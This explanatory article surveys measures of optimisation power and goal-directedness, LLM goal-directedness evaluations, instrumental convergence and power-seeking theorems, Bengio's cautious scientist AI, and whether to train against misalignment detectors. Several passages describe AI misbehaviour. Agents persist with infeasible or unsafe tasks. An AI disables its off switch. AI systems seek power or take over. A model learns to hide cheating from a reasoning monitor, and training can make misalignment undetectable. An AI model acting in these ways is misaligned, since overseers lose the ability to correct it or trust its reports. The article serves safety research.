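They began with a proposal from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Achieving the second best of eight outcomes gives a fraction of 2/8, so the score is 2 bits. If some outcomes are more likely than others, the fraction is replaced by the probability of doing at least this well under the default distribution, which gives the probabilities of outcomes if the agent does nothing or takes a default action. An action with uncertain results gets the average score of its outcomes.

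This score depends only on the order of the outcomes. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought that coming second out of three should count for more when the second outcome is nearly as good as the first. A utility function contains that information, but its units are arbitrary. Doubling every utility or adding five to each doesn't change the preferences, so it shouldn't change the score either.

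In their first attempt, they measured each utility from the worst possible outcome, then calculated what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. The best one contributes 4/7 of the total, so achieving it scores 0.81 bits. If a fourth outcome is added with utility −1,000 and no chance of happening, the original utilities become 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004 when measured from this new worst case. The best outcome then contributes almost exactly a third of the total, and the score rises to 1.58 bits.

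Adding an impossible catastrophe changes the score to 1.58 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's formula gives, so the utilities no longer affect it. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel mistakenly wrote that such an outcome could make the score arbitrarily low, when their formula approaches Yudkowsky's score as the imagined outcome gets worse. They were still right to reject a measure that depends on something that can't happen.

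John Wentworth turns utilities into bits another way, by converting a utility function u into a probability distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to 2^u. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to minimising cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to record what happens using a code designed for that distribution. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the probabilities are 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25, and the outcomes take about 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits to record. These bit counts differ by the same amounts as the utilities, so a bit is just a relabelled unit of utility, and doubling the utilities doubles the number of bits separating two actions.

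### Six desiderata and what follows from them

In a follow-up post that August, the two authors wrote down what they wanted from a measure. It should take a default distribution p, the distribution pₐ that an action produces, and a utility function u, and it should satisfy six conditions:

1. Continuity: small changes in p, pₐ or u make only small changes in the score.
2. Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying u by a positive number changes nothing.
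3. Invariance under translation: adding a constant to u changes nothing.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: an action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
5. Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. Convex-linearity: a probabilistic mixture of two distributions scores the weighted average of their scores.

The sixth condition, which preserves the analogy with Shannon, holds exactly when an action's score is the average of scores for individual outcomes, just as entropy is the average information content of individual messages. An informal seventh condition was that the measure be "interesting and not weird", and in particular that it give people more information than expected utility does.

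Proposition 1 of the post shows how little room the six formal conditions leave. A measure satisfies them if and only if it is the expected value, under pₐ, of some utility function that represents the same preferences as u. A continuous rule chooses the scale of that function, and its expected value under the default distribution must be zero. In other words,

OP(p, pₐ, u) = k × (expected utility under pₐ − expected utility under p),

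where k is positive and can depend on p and u but not on the action.

The proof first uses convex-linearity to write the measure as an average of scores for single outcomes. The two invariance conditions mean that those scores depend only on the preferences that u represents. Strict monotonicity means that averaging the scores ranks every gamble in the same order as averaging u. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard result on utility functions, then implies that the scores are u multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant that the fourth condition fixes.

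For a given default and utility function, any such measure puts actions in the same order as expected utility does, with the same relative gaps between them. Only k is left to choose, and it determines how scores compare across different situations or preferences. One option is to divide by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes, which the authors found valid but dull. A commenter on the May post suggested counting how many standard deviations an action improves on the default, which has the same form whenever the standard deviation isn't zero.

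MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel accepted that a subtler choice of k might still produce something interesting, but called the result moderately strong evidence against this. The remaining freedom in choosing k matters because a universal scale would be used to compare situations.

### Giving up one of the conditions

Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six. If the three equally likely outcomes from before have utilities 0, 3 and 4, an action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores −log₂(2/3), or about 0.58 bits. An action that gives an even chance of the best and the worst has an expected utility of 2, but scores half of the best outcome's 1.58 bits, or about 0.79 bits. The worse action scores higher because the best outcome's score depends on its rarity, regardless of how little better it is than the middle one. An action that leaves the default distribution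 unchanged should score zero, but it scores about 0.72 bits.

Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that drops convex-linearity instead. It measures disturbance without reference to any goal, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The optimisation in an action is the smallest disturbance to the default that would give a result at least as good. Any disturbance beyond that is wasted. If expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would restore expected utility to its original level.

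Suppose there are two outcomes, each with a default probability of 1/2, and an action raises the probability of the better one to 3/4. Garrabrant's measure gives the action a score of ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¾), or about 0.21 bits. Raising the probability to 5/8, halfway between 1/2 and 3/4, scores about 0.05 bits, rather than the 0.10 it would score if the measure were convex-linear. Guaranteeing the better outcome scores infinity, whereas Yudkowsky's formula gives it 1 bit. Garrabrant's measure satisfies the other five conditions, but it doesn't score individual outcomes, so it has a counterpart to Shannon's entropy but not to his information content.

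| Measure | What it calculates | Conditions it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | How unlikely the default was to do this well | Continuity, zero for unchanged expected utility, strict monotonicity |
| Yudkowsky with utilities | Share of default utility, measured from the worst outcome | The same three |
| Alex Altair | Change in expected utility divided by the size of its default level | Invariance under translation |
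| Garrabrant | Least disturbance needed for a result this good | Convex-linearity |

### Objections to the project

One reader questioned the fourth and fifth conditions by imagining that he wants to maximise his income and that a menial job pays more than robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. He asked why the robbery should take less optimisation power. The reply was that it would be reasonable to measure how difficult a result is to achieve instead of how desirable it is. But people may want to give credit only for useful optimisation, and a robbery that the robber neither enjoys nor profits from is not very impressive. On Garrabrant's measure, the extra effort would be wasted motion. The reader's example shows that "optimisation" covers at least two quantities, and the six conditions describe one of them with no argument for choosing it.

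Altair doubted that utilities belong in the measure. He saw optimisation as a system's state moving up an ordering. Natural selection and gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks) do this without weighing one gamble against another. An agent needs utilities because its actions have uncertain results. If it only ranks five states from A (worst) to E (best), it can't choose between two gambles: a 70% chance of D with a 30% chance of B, or a 60% chance of E with a 40% chance of A. It also needs to know how much better E is than D.

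One commenter suggested that a ball rolling downhill might have something like a utility function if it gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, but admitted that it would be circular to derive utilities from a system's typical behaviour and then use them to measure its optimisation. Altair said he had never needed the weights. If he is right, the counterexample to Yudkowsky's measure is much weaker, because it depends on comparing gambles.

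The default distribution drew more objections. Garrett Baker worried that an observer who understood an optimiser perfectly would never be surprised by it, and so would give it a score of zero. MacDermott answered with the example of a robot that tidies a room. Its owner gives the room a 1/2048 probability of being tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. Learning more about the robot doesn't change the score, because it compares the actual world with one without the robot. Another commenter found it strange for a fact about the robot to depend on someone's beliefs about an imaginary world. The reply was that an experimenter could observe the room with and without the robot.

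That works for a robot someone can leave out of the room. A passage from the post *Meaning and Agency*, quoted in the comments, describes a harder case, in which Yudkowsky's friend is driving him to the airport. He can't predict the turns but can predict the arrival. To measure the friend's optimisation, he has to imagine the friend turning at random. But his real beliefs already include a competent driver, so he expects to arrive whichever way the car turns. To construct the baseline, he has to remove the driver from his beliefs and keep everything else, which requires knowing where the agent is. So the measure can check an agent that someone has already found, but it doesn't solve MacDermott's own descriptive problem of identifying agents.

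### Goal-directedness as prediction

Yudkowsky had also linked optimisation to prediction. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he wrote that treating something as an optimiser is useful only if knowing its aims and its power shortens the description of what it will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, based on Dennett's similar idea that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict the system's behaviour. None of the posts listed on the mattmacdermott user page up to April 2025 is devoted to MEG.

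MEG starts with an ordinary causal graph, a candidate decision and a candidate utility function. For every level of expected utility the agent could attain, it takes the most random policy that attains that level. These policies are predictions of how an agent with this goal would behave at each level of competence, with as few further assumptions as possible. MEG is the accuracy of the best of these predictions minus the accuracy of guessing uniformly at random:

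MEG = max over predictions of E[log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1/number of actions)].

When there is only one decision, each action's predicted probability is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). Here β represents how rational the agent is, from 0 for random behaviour to infinity for optimal behaviour.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction also gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese, which requires β = log 2. In natural logarithms, the average log-probability of this prediction is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum.

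MEG measures how well a goal predicts what an agent does, whereas optimisation power measures what the agent achieved. A mouse that always turns right has 1 bit of optimisation power when the cheese happens to be there, because that outcome has a default probability of 1/2. Its MEG is zero, because knowing that it wants cheese doesn't help predict which way it turns. A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, since β can be negative. MEG therefore breaks strict monotonicity, so Proposition 1 doesn't constrain it. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who wants avoidance to count as negative could add a minus sign.

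They proved several properties:

- Rescaling or shifting the utility function doesn't change MEG. Doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the prediction the same.
- MEG lies between zero, for a uniformly random policy, and the sum of log(number of actions) over all decisions, for a policy that is uniquely optimal or uniquely worst. Larger problems therefore allow larger scores.
- A system has no goal-directedness towards anything its decisions can't affect.
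- If a set of variables S blocks every causal or statistical path between the decisions and a target T, the system is at least as goal-directed towards S as towards T. An agent with goals for next week will therefore also appear to have goals for tomorrow.

When the goal is unknown, MEG is the highest score across a class of utility functions, such as all functions of whether the mouse gets the cheese.

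### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent crosses from the top left to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. On 30% of moves, wind pushes the agent one square towards the cliff. The goal is worth 10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1. They calculated MEG for the true reward and trained a small neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour.

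They first made the agent act at random on a fraction of its moves. As that fraction rose from 10% to 90%, MEG fell from 2.4 to nearly zero with respect to the true reward, and from 26.1 to 0.09 with respect to the best utility function the network found. They then widened the goal from one square to four and measured the optimal policy's MEG each time.

| Squares in the goal | MEG, true reward | MEG, best utility function found |
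|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Their explanation is that reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying, so the score for the true reward falls, though not in the last row. The other score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal of just those squares predicts its route better. In the first row, the search did worse than the true reward. This can happen because training a network may miss the best function, so the result is only a lower bound.

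MEG drops from 37.8 for an optimal policy to 2.4 for one that moves at random a tenth of the time. This is probably because MEG's predictions make mistakes less likely the more reward they lose, while these agents are as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. An agent can therefore score poorly because its mistakes don't follow the pattern MEG predicts.

MEG doesn't require dividing variables into mechanisms and others, so it avoids the dispute over mechanisms in Kenton and colleagues' test for agents. But it describes behaviour only in the situations the system actually meets. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might distinguish a system's true goals from goals that merely fit its behaviour. *Goal-Directed Behaviour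 and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes such tests to distinguish a system that appears to have a goal from one with a mechanism that stores it.

The choice of variables also matters. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative.

### Whether the measure is objective

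Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Several of their examples involve a goal that the agent's behaviour can't affect. If a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other, so they say the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards everything it can't influence. In another example, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

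These cases are not a serious problem for MEG. If every policy has the same expected utility, the goal predicts only random behaviour, so MEG is zero. That score correctly shows that the goal does not help predict behaviour, even though, as Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote, zero is then also the highest possible score.

Their objection about granularity is stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might also go only if it can eat the cheese right away, or go even if it has to wait. These are different goals, and the same behaviour may fit many of them. MEG can only compare the candidate goals a modeller supplies. The result about next week and tomorrow adds to the difficulty, because a step towards a goal can look as much like a goal as the goal itself.

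They also add a second mouse. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and each mouse's best policy depends on the other's. A modeller could hold one mouse's policy fixed and calculate MEG for the other, but the prediction might fail once the first mouse adapted.

MacDermott and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, answers the general worry that goals are only interpretations by arguing that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. This is close to the view of Rajcic and Søgaard, who accept such measures as tools if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. MacDermott and colleagues had already described MEG as measuring the evidence that a chosen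 set of variables provides, and warned that a low score doesn't show that a system lacks goals. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a score that depends on the modeller's choices should be called a property of the system.

### Measuring language models

MEG co-author Tom Everitt later raised a different problem. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MEG, mix goal-directedness with ability. The 80% mouse illustrates this, since it scores 0.19 whether it is careless or simply can't smell very well. They define goal-directedness as the willingness to use one's capabilities for a given goal:

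goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance).

In one task, Everitt and colleagues had models build the tallest two-block tower they could after taking as many noisy measurements as they liked. They tested each ability separately, then simulated how well a model would do if it combined them all. If random choices built towers averaging 15 cm, the simulation gave 17 cm and the model managed 16 cm, it would score 0.5 because its result was halfway between the two.

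Every model took fewer measurements per block when asked to build towers than when asked only to measure the blocks. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then proceeded without taking them. Of the models tested in spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models' ranking was similar across four tasks, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The scores measure only how fully a model pursues the goal in its prompt. A model trained to finish quickly may be pursuing that goal instead, and would score as less goal-directed.

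An agent can put little effort into a task, for example by not checking its work, and still persist when it should stop. *Just Do It!?* (2025) measured how often agents that operate computers pursue a task regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or reliable, and found an average of 80.8% across models. One task was to create a 20,000 GB swap partition, which was impossible. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, at 63.3%. Because an agent can fail in both ways, a single number for goal-directedness could hide the behaviour that matters for safety.

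In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, find its way through grids, and trained a small network to read a map of the grid from the model's internal activations. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. On ordinary grids, an average of 58% of its mistaken moves would have been correct if the decoded map were accurate. This suggests that many failures came from an inaccurate internal picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

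But the model's moves fitted the true grid better overall than they fitted the decoded map, which is some evidence against the map representing its beliefs. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to single locations for the agent and the goal. When they altered the activations, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, so they have not yet shown that the decoded map guides its moves.

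## Whether capable AI must pursue outcomes, and how to use a test for misalignment

Measures of goal-directedness such as MEG are based on how well a given utility function predicts a system's behavior. But a capable AI system might not have any outcome as its ultimate goal. In April 2025, MacDermott asked on LessWrong whether instrumental convergence would still apply to such systems, using virtue-driven agents as his example.

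Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different goals will pursue the same few subgoals, such as gaining power. The philosopher Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes it as two steps, that a wide variety of agents will find that power helps them achieve their goals, and that they will therefore pursue it. If the thesis is right, an AI system could be dangerous even if its goal had nothing to do with power. MacDermott did not dispute the thesis for pure consequentialists, which are agents that do whatever they expect to bring about the outcome they want.

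### The good friend and the birthday party

Suppose someone who wants to be a good friend decides to organise a birthday party. To make it go well, she picks a date when people are free and a room large enough to hold them. MacDermott describes an agent like this as having an outer loop, in which it tries to embody a trait and decides which outcomes are worth planning for, and an inner loop, in which it chooses actions to achieve those outcomes. Such an agent can be very competent without wanting to maximise the amount of friendship in the world.

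MacDermott posed this as a question and admitted that he had no crisp definition of a virtue-driven agent. He also made up a trait, being a "schmoyal schmend", and asked why anyone would expect taking over the world to be the best way to be one. The made-up trait matters because instrumental convergence is a claim about agents in general, and it would be unsurprising if a few carefully chosen virtues ruled out a takeover.

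One commenter doubted that virtues can drive an intelligent agent. A consequentialist has a general way to turn intelligence into action, by predicting what each plan would lead to and choosing the best. The commenter had looked for a comparable procedure for virtues and found nothing convincing. Programmers could write out a loyal friend's responses case by case, and the program would avoid instrumental convergence, but they would have to write more for every new situation. A chess program that searches ahead doesn't need such a list, because one table of piece values influences nearly all of its moves.

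Another participant replied that virtue ethics has always included practical wisdom, which involves predicting consequences. This is true, but it doesn't supply the procedure MacDermott's agent lacks, which is a general way to work out what a good friend would do. The agent can borrow the consequentialist's procedure for its inner loop.

A second critic thought MacDermott had hidden most of the difficulty in the idea that the inner planner acts "in service of" the outer loop. Anyone who knew how to arrange that could probably use the same technique to build a planner that serves people directly. MacDermott said he might later develop his "currently-very-loose picture" of why such agents could plausibly arise, but he wasn't sure this would show how to build a planner that serves people. Training might produce a two-loop agent without anyone knowing how to make one on purpose, but then nobody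 could rely on getting one.

The same critic argued that even an obedient planner might seek power if its task were hard enough. People will probably want advanced AI to help prevent takeovers by other AI systems, and the easiest way to do that may be to become powerful enough to take over. An easy task, such as organising a party, takes little power, but it is safe only if the planner stops at a good enough plan. Otherwise, the planner gains from any power that even slightly improves its chances of success.

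MacDermott accepted that the difficulty of the task matters, but suggested that a virtue might limit which actions the planner considers. The critic replied that any larger goal limits its subgoals in this way, so the virtue adds nothing. This reply seems to overlook that a consequentialist's larger goal rules out only methods that set it back more than they advance it, whereas a virtue could rule out threatening the guests however well that worked.

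A harder case for MacDermott is an agent that treats its virtue as something to maximise. An AI that wants to be an equal partner to others might gain enormous power so that it can enforce equality on everyone. A defender said that the agent would simply take the virtuous action, without optimising for virtue, and a critic asked what the difference was. MacDermott thought this question was central. He wrote that a powerful agent might work hard now to be more virtuous later, or it might "just kinda chill and embody the virtue now". In Thorstad's terms, both agents could find power useful, but only the first would pursue it. MacDermott found both conceivable, and concluded that he might need to explain why virtue-driven AI would arise at all, then see which kind the explanation predicts.

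Even some consequentialists have little use for power. One commenter imagined a superintelligent child who cares only about how much candy it eats in the next ten minutes, and so would not spend that time conquering the world. The commenter added that this doesn't make alignment any easier.

### Whether every decision-maker has a utility function

The participant who defended practical wisdom also claimed that anything that makes decisions implies a utility function, and that a virtuous agent's utility increases with its intelligence. The reply was that the first claim is true only in a boring sense, because if utilities can depend on the agent's actions, someone can always assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else.

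The claim fails if utilities attach only to states of the world and can't all be equal. Suppose there are two rooms, and an agent always moves to the other room even though it could stay where it is. For each move to maximise utility, the room the agent enters must have at least as much utility as the room it leaves. Since the agent moves in both directions, the two rooms must have the same utility, which gives it no reason to move.

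The commenter who had asked for a procedure offered a counterexample to the claim about intelligence, in which true virtue consists of eating ice cream. An agent that isn't very bright overlooks a chance to get ice cream and takes a little money instead. An observer who infers its utility function from its choices will conclude that it prefers the money. If the agent becomes bright enough to notice the ice cream, it will choose that instead and score worse on the inferred function. The other participant conceded that he was wrong to make the claim unconditionally, though he still thought intelligence would help any virtuous agent that wasn't badly confused.

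Neither sense of "utility function" answers MacDermott's question. In the broader sense, some utility function fits any behaviour, so having one is no reason to expect an agent to seek power. A virtue-driven agent may not have a utility function in the more restrictive sense.

The thread also includes the example of keeping an accurate log of events, a virtue that is easy to state as a rule but hard to state as a goal. An agent told to minimise the difference between the events and the log might change the events to match the log.

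### What the power-seeking theorems support

Several researchers have tried to prove versions of instrumental convergence. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post by Alex Turner, concerns Markov decision processes, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. To illustrate the main idea, suppose one door leads to a single room and another leads to three. The best room is behind the second door in three quarters of the agent's possible rankings of the four rooms, so most goals favour the door that leaves more options open.

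In a comment, MacDermott suggested that such results could have been presented as good news. Their author started from the premise that seeking power is bad and concluded that optimal agents will tend to do something bad. Someone who started from the premise that irreversible changes are bad could use the same proofs to conclude that optimal agents will tend to avoid them. MacDermott didn't think this framing was better, but he expected it would have reassured many readers about corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction. He warned against changing one's views much because of formal results that leave so much room for interpretation.

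The warning is fair, but the reassuring version has a weakness. The theorems are about the agent's own options, and an AI that disables its off switch keeps more options for itself while taking one away from its owners.

Turner later criticised the work for another reason. In May 2023 he added a note calling his post "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gave an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power* no longer assumes that agents are optimal. Its results depend on whether changing a setting, such as the utility function, can redirect an agent towards different outcomes. They cover satisficers, which settle for a good enough outcome, and even agents that minimise expected utility.

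Turner thinks these results are informative about agents that judge a choice by its outcome, such as how many diamonds it produces. MacDermott's virtue-driven agent may not choose that way. One commenter combined the theorems with a separate result about shutdown and suggested that a corrigible agent may have to care about means as well as ends.

### Bengio's proposal for AI that is not an agent

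Another way to avoid pure consequentialists is to build AI that isn't an agent. In *AI Scientists*, Bengio proposed systems that generate theories but never act autonomously in the world, and argued that people could benefit from them without solving the alignment problem. MacDermott's LessWrong post *Bengio's Alignment Proposal* reproduces in full a later version of the plan, Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*.

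The cautious version considers many hypotheses about the world at once. Each hypothesis H starts with a weight, which can favour shorter descriptions as AIXI does. The system then multiplies this weight by the probability that H gives to the data D. Given a proposed action a in context c, it looks for any hypothesis with

P(H, harm | a, c, D) > threshold,

and rejects the action if it finds one. The correct hypothesis should be among the plausible ones, so if it predicts harm, the check should catch it. Nobody can do this calculation exactly, so Bengio wants neural networks to approximate it, with errors that shrink as computing power grows. The most dangerous error would be to overlook a plausible hypothesis that predicts catastrophe.

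Commenters thought the hard part was finding out whether a hypothesis implies harm, especially when people can't judge the action themselves. Someone replied that the system could also consider many interpretations of "harm" and reject any action that was harmful under any plausible one. A critic answered that this would probably paralyse the system, because one fairly plausible interpretation is that anything people don't understand is harmful. Another commenter didn't mind an AI that freezes in an emergency, since it could still invent things, but he worried that if it never did anything useful, its programmers would keep lowering its caution until it did.

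MacDermott later helped develop the case for such systems in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), co-authored with Bengio, Cohen and others. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the core of the design as a predictor that estimates the probability that a given statement is true. According to Wiblin, who conducted the interview, Bengio now believes that developers can turn this predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. That would answer the complaint that people want agents, but the plan would no longer avoid agency. Critics doubt that the guarantees would be that strong in practice, and think the system may arrive too late to matter.

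### Selecting with a test and training on it

In March 2025 MacDermott argued that training against a misalignment detector is very different from validating against one, which means using it only to accept or reject finished models.

He imagined developers with a list of ideas for training aligned AI, of which only 10% work. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. They choose an idea at random, train a model and run the test at the end. If the model fails, they discard it and try another idea. With 100 candidate models, the expected results are:

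| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 10 | 90 |
| Pass | 9 | 9 |
| Fail | 1 | 81 |

Half of the 18 models that pass are aligned, so the developers end up with an aligned model 50% of the time. On average they have to train between five and six models to get one that passes.

Now suppose they penalise the model during training whenever it fails the test. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails is very similar to a misaligned model that passes, so a small change is enough to satisfy the test. Training will then mostly turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment, and the chance that the final model is aligned stays near 10%. The 50% follows directly from Bayes' rule, but he acknowledged that this half of the argument is not strictly mathematical, because nobody can be sure how the penalty will affect training.

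In his example, Alice and Bob are each looking for a French speaker to receive a gift of £1,000,000. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds". The first person who can do it turns out to speak French. Bob puts up a poster offering the money to the first person who can say the phrase in French, and the first passer-by looks it up. Both use the same test, but Alice uses it to find a French speaker, while Bob's offer gives everyone a reason to pass it, whether or not they speak French.

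Real validation falls between these cases. Researchers use earlier scores to decide what to try next and usually want the highest score possible, so they optimize against the test to some extent. MacDermott thinks validation is still much closer to random search than ordinary training is, and notes that overfitting to validation data is a much smaller problem in practice than overfitting to training data.

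He also conceded that the benefit depends on his numbers. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being aligned. Passing seven independent tests of that quality would raise the chance to about 56%, but it would be difficult to find seven that don't share blind spots.

The training ideas may not be independent either. One commenter expected that many of them will work if alignment is easy, and almost none will if it is hard. MacDermott agreed that his argument matters only when some ideas work and others don't. In an extreme case, there might be a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes the test, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first fails and the second passes, the results cancel out and the chance is back to 10%.

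### Responses to the validation argument

A response post objected that training on a test can also make aligned models more common. It used the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) ÷ P(pass | misaligned).

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, and passing the test multiplies them by 9, giving even odds. If training on the test leaves it unable to distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones, the multiplier falls to 1, but the odds before the test might also rise. If the training made 60% of models aligned, developers would do better than the 50% they get with MacDermott's method, even with an uninformative test.

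The author suggested that this could happen if a model's values form early and persist. Rewarding signs of good values might shape a model while it is too weak to fake them, even if a stronger model could fake them easily. The author also doubted that developers could afford to discard many training runs costing $10 billion each, and thought a good test would be better used on trial models, to learn which training ideas are bad and drop them.

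The algebra is correct, and it shows that MacDermott overstated his case in calling training against a detector "doomed" as a general rule. His example assumes that training on the test does not make alignment more common. The response shows that this assumption can fail, but not how often.

A 2026 LessWrong post continued the argument by discussing whether to train language models against monitors of their behaviour and written reasoning. Its author cited MacDermott's example but tentatively favoured training on more tests, provided they are strong and varied, while keeping others for evaluation. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had already pointed out that all alignment training rewards some imperfect sign of good behaviour, so developers have to decide which signs to train on. An OpenAI experiment had also provided some evidence for MacDermott's worry. Researchers trained a model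 on coding tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed cheating, and it learned to cheat without making this obvious in its reasoning.

Commenters on the 2026 post mostly argued for holding something back from training. One called a held-out test a basic requirement of machine learning and was surprised at how often people argued for doing without it. The author replied that parents don't usually avoid teaching a child good behaviour just so they can test for it later. But a developer may have few independent ways of checking a model, while parents see their children in many unplanned situations.

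How useful a held-out test is depends on whether it misses the same things as the tests used in training. One commenter proposed measuring this by training a model against one of several methods for detecting misalignment, then checking how much worse the others become at catching the remaining bad behaviour.
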